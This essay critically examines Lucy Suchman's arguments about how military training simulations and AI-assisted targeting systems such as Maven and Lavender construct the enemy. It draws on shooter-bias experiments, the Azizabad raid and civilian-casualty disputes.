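The fourth step draws on Gregory's (2011) study of drones, *From a View to a Kill*. Gregory thinks drone crews feel close to American troops, and he rejects the common complaint that they kill casually because they are far away. His main example is an attack in Afghanistan's Oruzgan province in February 2010, when a crew in Nevada followed three vehicles they believed were threatening a Special Forces team. The crew hoped that the objects they saw were rifles. When the passengers got out to pray, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. Helicopters then attacked and killed at least 23 people, all civilians. Gregory concludes that the view from the air and the view from the ground are both "always 'ours'".

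Suchman extends this to infantrymen, who are physically in the room. It fits the projections very well, because an avatar has only a front, which faces the door, and nobody can watch the Marines come in from where the woman in the headscarf stands. Role-players, however, saw the raid from inside the house, though they were there to perform. By 2013 they were first-generation Afghan immigrants, according to Schaffer and colleagues, and they played village elders and fertiliser salesmen as well as insurgents. Suchman's statement that the soldier's view is "always and only" from one side is about right for the trainee but too strong as a description of everyone in the building.

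The second step, that the simulations produce an enemy, is harder to accept, because a man who fires at Marines in Ramadi does so whether or not anyone in California has projected his likeness on a wall. Suchman allows for this by writing that the enemy is "not simply out there", rather than not out there at all. On a modest reading, she is saying that Marines need some picture of an enemy before they can identify one, and that training supplies part of it. The films support that well. On a stronger reading, training changes who is killed and whom the military counts as an enemy afterwards. She hints at this by citing a disputed American raid on the Afghan village of Azizabad in 2008, but she has no evidence that a simulator shaped what the troops did there.

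Suchman's wording shifts between a cautious claim and a stronger one, and her evidence better supports the cautious one. She writes that simulations like FlatWorld "might" confine soldiers to their own view, but a page later she rules out every account of the enemy that is not performative.

### Two films and no trainees

Suchman did not observe any training. J gave his tour to impress an audience. The PBS crew were journalists, but they filmed a demonstration and took part in it on the director's terms. The figures were not there just for the cameras, though, since Marine Corps Systems Command also describes life-size civilians and insurgents on one wall after another. But the hesitation that Schwetje saw in front of the avatars suggests that the projected enemy was not very convincing. Suchman could answer that the enemy doesn't have to be convincing, since soldiers learn the shape of a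 paper silhouette on a rifle range even though it convinces nobody.

Dan Leopard's account of his 2005 visit is a partial check on Suchman's case. The first virtual person he met was an American, Sergeant Jon Blackwell, who smiled, introduced himself and chatted with the guide in obviously canned answers. Leopard described the enemy in the alley as "swarthy" and mentions no conversation with him. So a second scholar, who was in the room himself, found much the same casting. He also asked whether "friend or foe" was a good way to think about people and their programmed counterparts, though he granted that in combat it matters who is behind the door. Leopard acknowledged that he, too, was on a publicity tour, and he suspected that most press coverage of FlatWorld followed the institute's own promotional material. His account confirms what visitors saw but provides no evidence about trainees.

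The best evidence from outside the films is the 2013 software, with its "hostile" and "non-hostile" roles. Schaffer and colleagues explain that a role kept operators from accidentally making a character do something nonsensical. It also determined what the character did when the software controlled it, or when the operator sent one command to everyone in the scene.

Anyone who grades a decision needs a right answer. An instructor cannot tell a Marine that he shot the wrong person unless somebody has already decided who the wrong person was, and a police academy with an all-local cast would have to do the same. The program fixes the enemy before any Marine arrives, which seems to fit Suchman's argument, but the labels don't specify race, dress or religion, and by themselves they show only that the IIT was a test.

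Other parts of the design support Suchman's case better. Schaffer and colleagues describe no character who changes role. In an actual village, a man may turn against Marines because they have just broken down his door, but a scenario with fixed roles cannot include him. Its enemy is always someone who was hostile before the Marines came, which is the assumption Suchman attacks. Language also still separates the Marines from the avatars. The avatars could respond to particular phrases, such as "surrender!" and "get down!", and the builders suggested a stock reply to anything else, along the lines of "No speak English! Don't shoot!"

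The builders projected children because using real ones might be illegal or immoral, and old people because they were hard to hire. No such practical constraint explains why the hostile figures in the two films are all foreign men. Designers could keep the "hostile" label and vary everything else, so that on some runs the threat spoke English or was a woman, and on others the man in the scarf was the one to protect. Marines could still be right or wrong about whom they shot, but dress and language would no longer help them guess.

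## Can an enemy be recognised? From trained Marines to automated targeting

The Marine Corps assumes that a threat is already in the room when a Marine enters, but the categories he brings with him may help to create it. One shot in *Full Immersion* shows a man in a chequered scarf pointing a rifle at the viewer. Beside him is a younger man, apparently kneeling, with his arms at his sides. Together with the woman in a headscarf who appears elsewhere in the film, they give a Marine three people to judge.

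The Marine can see the man's rifle and where it points. If the man fires, the Marine will see and hear that too. None of this depends on what anyone calls the man, who could be an insurgent, an off-duty policeman or a householder who thinks robbers have broken down his door. In each case the man is about to shoot the Marine, who may defend himself without knowing which of these the man is.

"Insurgent" and "civilian" are judgements about whose side a person is on and what he has been doing, and a Marine also has to apply them to people who aren't pointing a weapon at him. The kneeling youth may be the gunman's brother, his prisoner or his lookout. In a real house, no designer has decided which he is, so the Marine has to decide for himself from the youth's age, sex, clothes and companions.

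The strongest version of Suchman's claim therefore fails when someone is actually shooting, because the shot identifies the shooter. But a narrower version holds, because soldiers and their commanders still use categories to decide who else is on the shooter's side, both before the shooting and when they count the dead.

### The raid on Azizabad

Suchman's one example from an actual battlefield is about counting the dead. On the night of 21 August 2008, American and Afghan troops entered the village of Azizabad, in western Afghanistan, to capture a Taliban commander and called in air support. Suchman writes that the episode "reads like something out of the IIT".

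US Air Forces Central published the first coalition findings, which were that 30 to 35 Taliban and five to seven civilians had been killed. The Afghan government and the United Nations put the civilian dead at about 90. The coalition then had to reopen its investigation. Brigadier General Michael Callan, who led the new inquiry, reported 33 civilians and 22 militants killed, according to CBS News' *U.S. Ups Afghan Civilian Death Toll*. Suchman is therefore wrong to describe the reopened investigation as "confirming the larger number of civilian deaths". The US military rejected the figure of 90, saying that it relied mainly on villagers' statements and limited forensic evidence. Human Rights Watch (2009) called Callan's methods weak and noted that three separate investigations had found between 78 and 92 civilian deaths.

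The correct figures still support the narrower version of Suchman's claim. Callan counted at least eight fewer militants than the first investigators had. The first investigators had also found evidence that the commander, Mullah Sadiq, was among the dead, but a few days later a man rang Radio Liberty to say that he was Sadiq and had not been in the village that night. Reporters there recognised his voice. General David McKiernan, the American commander in Afghanistan, had described the 30 to 35 bodies as "men of military age", while the official findings listed the same number as Taliban. The match is what one would expect from Wilke's argument about civilians, though it doesn't prove that anyone counted every adult man as a fighter.

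Callan nevertheless maintained that the commander on the ground had made a positive identification before attacking. According to his summary, which RFE/RL quoted, the troops came under fire and did not know that the militants had taken up positions close to civilians. On this account, the troops identified the people shooting at them and also killed 33 others they didn't know were there, so they did not mistake any villager for a gunman. Suchman notes that the village had ties to the Afghan police and to American reconstruction projects, and that its residents said they opposed the Taliban, so even the identity of the shooters is in dispute. However, a gunship attack on a compound at night is very different from a Marine's encounter with someone in a doorway.

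### Headgear and the decision to shoot

Psychologists have tested more directly whether a person's dress changes the decision to shoot when the weapon is in plain view. Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson (2008), in *The turban effect*, had 66 students at an Australian university play a computer game in which people appeared on the balconies of an apartment building holding a gun, a mug or a bottle. The students had 800 milliseconds to press one key to shoot or another to hold fire. The researchers made the figures from photographs of 16 men and women, each shown both bareheaded and in a white turban or hijab. The scoring encouraged shooting, because a student lost 40 points for sparing an armed person and 20 for shooting an unarmed one.

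The researchers analysed results from 59 of the students using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much they favour one answer. β measures this second tendency and is 1 for someone with no leaning and lower for someone readier to shoot. It averaged 0.872 for figures in headgear and 0.935 for bareheaded ones. The students were also slightly worse at telling guns from mugs and bottles when the figure wore headgear.

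Before the game, the researchers had sent each student flattering, neutral or insulting feedback to change his or her mood. Averaging their results within each mood shows that the effect was very uneven:

| Mood | β, turban or hijab | β, bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Angry | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The "turban effect" came mostly from students in a good mood, and those in a neutral mood hardly showed it. The researchers had predicted something like this, because other experiments suggest that cheerful people rely more on stereotypes. Marines outside a door are unlikely to be cheerful, so the result is a poor guide to how they would behave.

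Follow-up studies have mostly varied the face, not the headgear. In *The shooter bias*, Essien, Stelter and colleagues ran the standard game with 164 people, who shot armed Arab-Muslim figures faster than armed white ones. In *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2023) ran three studies in Germany. With 630 milliseconds to respond, neither police nor civilians showed any bias. With 850 milliseconds both did, and so did another group of civilians tested online. The bias appeared mainly in responses to armed figures. Participants shot armed Arab men faster and with fewer errors than armed white men, so the typical mistake was failing to shoot an armed white man rather than shooting an unarmed Arab man. In *Evidence of ingroup bias on the shooter task in a Saudi sample*, Schofield, Deckman and colleagues varied the headgear again, but with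 only 37 men.

Appearance can therefore affect a decision to shoot even when the gun is visible, at least for some people under some time limits. This supports Suchman, because it makes what a Marine sees harder to separate from what he assigns. But these participants already held their stereotypes before the experiments. Finding out whether a simulator adds to them would require training one group against only foreign enemies and another against a mixed cast, then testing both. None of these researchers did that. The closest evidence is an earlier comparison, reviewed by Stelter and colleagues, in which police from special units showed more racial bias in their readiness to shoot than patrol officers or civilians. Their training may be the reason, but so may their work or the kind of officer who joins such a unit.

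### More realism, and whose

If simulators teach stereotypes, the natural remedy is to make them more realistic, with better villages and more people who know the country. The Army tried this at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, where it built thirteen mock Iraqi and Afghan villages after 2003. In *Weaponizing Affect*, Rice describes filming there in 2007 and 2012. On the first visit, the village of Medina Wasl consisted of thirteen cargo containers with false fronts. By the second, it had more than 200 structures and had been renamed Ertebat Shar because it now represented a village in Afghanistan.

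A replica of an ancient Iraqi statue stood in the middle of the training site at Fort Irwin. The staff kept it because they could safely set off large gunpowder charges hidden at its base. A woman from the nearby town of Barstow, who knew very little about Afghanistan, wore a burqa and played an Afghan's second wife. She had no lines in public, and she cost less than someone who spoke Pashto. Technicians could release the smells of burning flesh, roast beef and apple pie into the street. Rice concludes that Fort Irwin was realistic in the way an action film is, with convincing wounds and explosions, and that this realism had little to do with Iraqi or Afghan culture.

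Rice also reports a 2007 study by Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who visited Fort Irwin three times. Docherty found that American soldiers played all the insurgents and none of them spoke Arabic, so trainees soon worked out that anyone speaking Arabic was not an insurgent. This was the opposite of the association in FlatWorld, where the masked gunman shouted in Arabic, and it would have been useless or fatal in Iraq. Trainees pick up whatever cue the casting gives them, so a simulation with a foreign cast doesn't always teach them to fear foreigners. Docherty thought the towns were too small and the Iraqi role-players too few, which implies that more realism would help.

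Work by the anthropologist Nomi Stone suggests that hiring more Iraqis may not be enough. *Living the Laughscream* draws on her 26 months of fieldwork among Iraqi role-players and refugees. The people who ran the exercises set "left and right limits" on what role-players could say and do, and cast them as types such as the corrupt mayor or the mourning mother. Kurds played Arabs, and when a contractor ran short of Afghans, Iraqis played them. In one scenario, women wailed over the small coffin of a child crushed by an American tank. The soldiers had to offer condolences and also find out whether the family had links to a militia.

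Most role-players kept quiet about mistakes because they wanted to keep their jobs. Stone, playing a teenage villager, tested the limits by asking the soldiers whether there were Muslims in America. The Iraqi cultural adviser stopped her because religion was not in the scenario. During the break, a role-player called Hussein told her about a militia that had stopped his bus in Baghdad and asked the passengers their sect. His friend said Shia, and the gunmen shot him. Hussein, whose parents came from both sects, said Sunni. The gunmen were suspicious of his Shia name but let him live because he was pale. After the break, Hussein went back inside and asked the soldiers in formal Arabic whether they liked grapes.

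Hussein knew from experience how armed men sort strangers into friends and enemies, and how arbitrary the signs can be. The soldiers were there to learn something very similar, but the rules of the exercise prevented them from learning what he knew.

Stone also gives a counterexample. Ghaith, another cultural adviser, noticed that soldiers had let an elderly man into a mock polling station without searching him, because someone had told them to respect old people. Ghaith told them to worry about whether the man had a suicide belt. One of the soldiers later served nine months in Iraq and came back to say how much the training had helped him. Ghaith had corrected the stereotype that old men are harmless, but this gave the soldiers one more kind of Iraqi to suspect. Better knowledge of a country can make soldiers either more or less suspicious of its people.

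Stone's evidence suggests that the accuracy of the set matters less than whether people who know the country are allowed to contradict the script. But that evidence is about what role-players could say, and neither Stone nor Rice followed the trainees to war to see whom they shot.

### What Suchman says about machines

*Configuring the Other* touches on automation in two places. Suchman writes that the IIT promises to make Marines "reliably machine-like" in their decisions. She also defines "interface" broadly enough to include armed drones and robots, but says her focus is training simulations. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for software that helps find targets, began nine months after the article appeared.

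Suchman's argument about such software comes from later work. *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) complains that military talk of accuracy confuses whether a weapon hits what its crew aimed at with whether that was a legitimate target. The share of strikes that hit a legitimate target is the product of the two success rates. To use invented figures, suppose a missile hits its target 98 per cent of the time but only 70 per cent of targets are legitimate. Then about 69 per cent of strikes hit a legitimate target, and a missile that never missed would raise that only to 70 per cent.

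Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, launched Maven in April 2017 to get useful intelligence out of more drone video than analysts could watch. People trained the software by labelling 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories that included "ISIS pickup truck". UT Austin iSchool's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026) reports a lecture on 10 March 2026 in which Suchman said that anyone could recognise the truck, but that belonging to ISIS is "not something that the object itself carries with it".

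The problem gets worse when software is trained to apply the label. Engineers call the labelled images "ground truth" and score a program by how often it agrees with them. If the people labelling had wrongly marked farmers' trucks as ISIS trucks, a program that repeated their mistake would score well. Suchman makes this argument in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025). However, her example rests on little more than a name, because the Pentagon has not said what made a truck an ISIS truck. If the label meant a pickup with a heavy gun bolted to the back, it was more a description of the vehicle than a claim that its users belonged to ISIS.

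Some of what Maven does is easier to defend. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book about Maven, described its first trials in Somalia to Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The labels flickered on and off and marked everything in sight, and analysts soon stopped using the software. After adjustments, it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Camera footage can support the label "person", but whether that person was an enemy was a separate question.

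At the other extreme, affiliation was entirely inferred. Lavender, an Israeli system that Suchman describes from Yuval Abraham's reporting, scored people in its population data from 1 to 100 by how closely their records resembled those of known militants, and marked some 37,000 as probable militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking that the person was a man, so the human check covered almost nothing else.

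### Robert Work's hypothesis

In a public discussion in February 2021, Robert Work argued for using AI. He said that misidentifying the target is the biggest cause of mistaken attacks, and that people make mistakes all the time in battle. He suggested that AI might make fewer and so reduce deaths among civilians and friendly troops. He called this a hypothesis still to be proven, but thought it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis".

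Suchman replies that Work is using human failure to justify automation, although the software inherits the same flawed categories. This is a strong objection to Lavender, but it is weaker where the mistake is about something visible. The drone crew over Oruzgan hoped that the objects they saw were rifles, and that hope would not affect a program. At Azizabad, by the American account, the troops did not know that civilians were nearby, and software that could detect people might have warned them. Suchman's statement in the 2020 article that "there is no technological solution to this problem" is right about deciding whose side someone is on, but too sweeping if it includes detecting whether anyone is there.

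American forces have used AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war in Iran on a scale that Work could only speculate about. They struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven and from Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to an article by the political scientist Jon Lindsay that Georgia Tech (2026) republished. People still made the final decision to strike. But Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that Maven let computers take over at three of the six points in the decision process where a human had been involved, and reduced the human to a supervisor at a fourth.

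On 28 February a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them pupils. The building had housed an Iranian military facility more than a decade earlier. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett suggest that outdated data may have contributed to the strike. If so, the missile accurately hit a wrongly chosen target, which is the distinction Suchman draws. But Work could also cite the case, since software that compared old records with new pictures might have noticed a school. Whether AI had played any part was still under investigation in April 2026.

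Dorsey and Moffett also point to about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran and ask why the toll is so high if the new systems are so precise. The total isn't enough to answer Work's question, because it doesn't show how often the targeting was wrong or how often people working without AI would have been wrong. The total also depends heavily on how many targets a military chooses to attack. If AI halved the share of strikes that were mistaken while commanders tripled the number of strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half.

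Suchman thinks the purpose of these systems has already moved from accuracy to speed. She cites an Israeli military spokesman who said of the bombing of Gaza that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer, blames organisations more than machines, and suspects that loose Israeli rules of engagement killed more civilians than excessive trust in Lavender did. Their views overlap, and in 2020 Suchman drew on his account of a special operations unit in Iraq whose targeting reinforced its own preference for raids. But Lindsay thinks a well-run military can make good use of these tools, while Suchman would put the money into diplomacy.

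Testing Work's hypothesis would require error rates for similar decisions made with and without AI, checked by people who did not choose the targets. Suchman observes in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the systems identify threats correctly.
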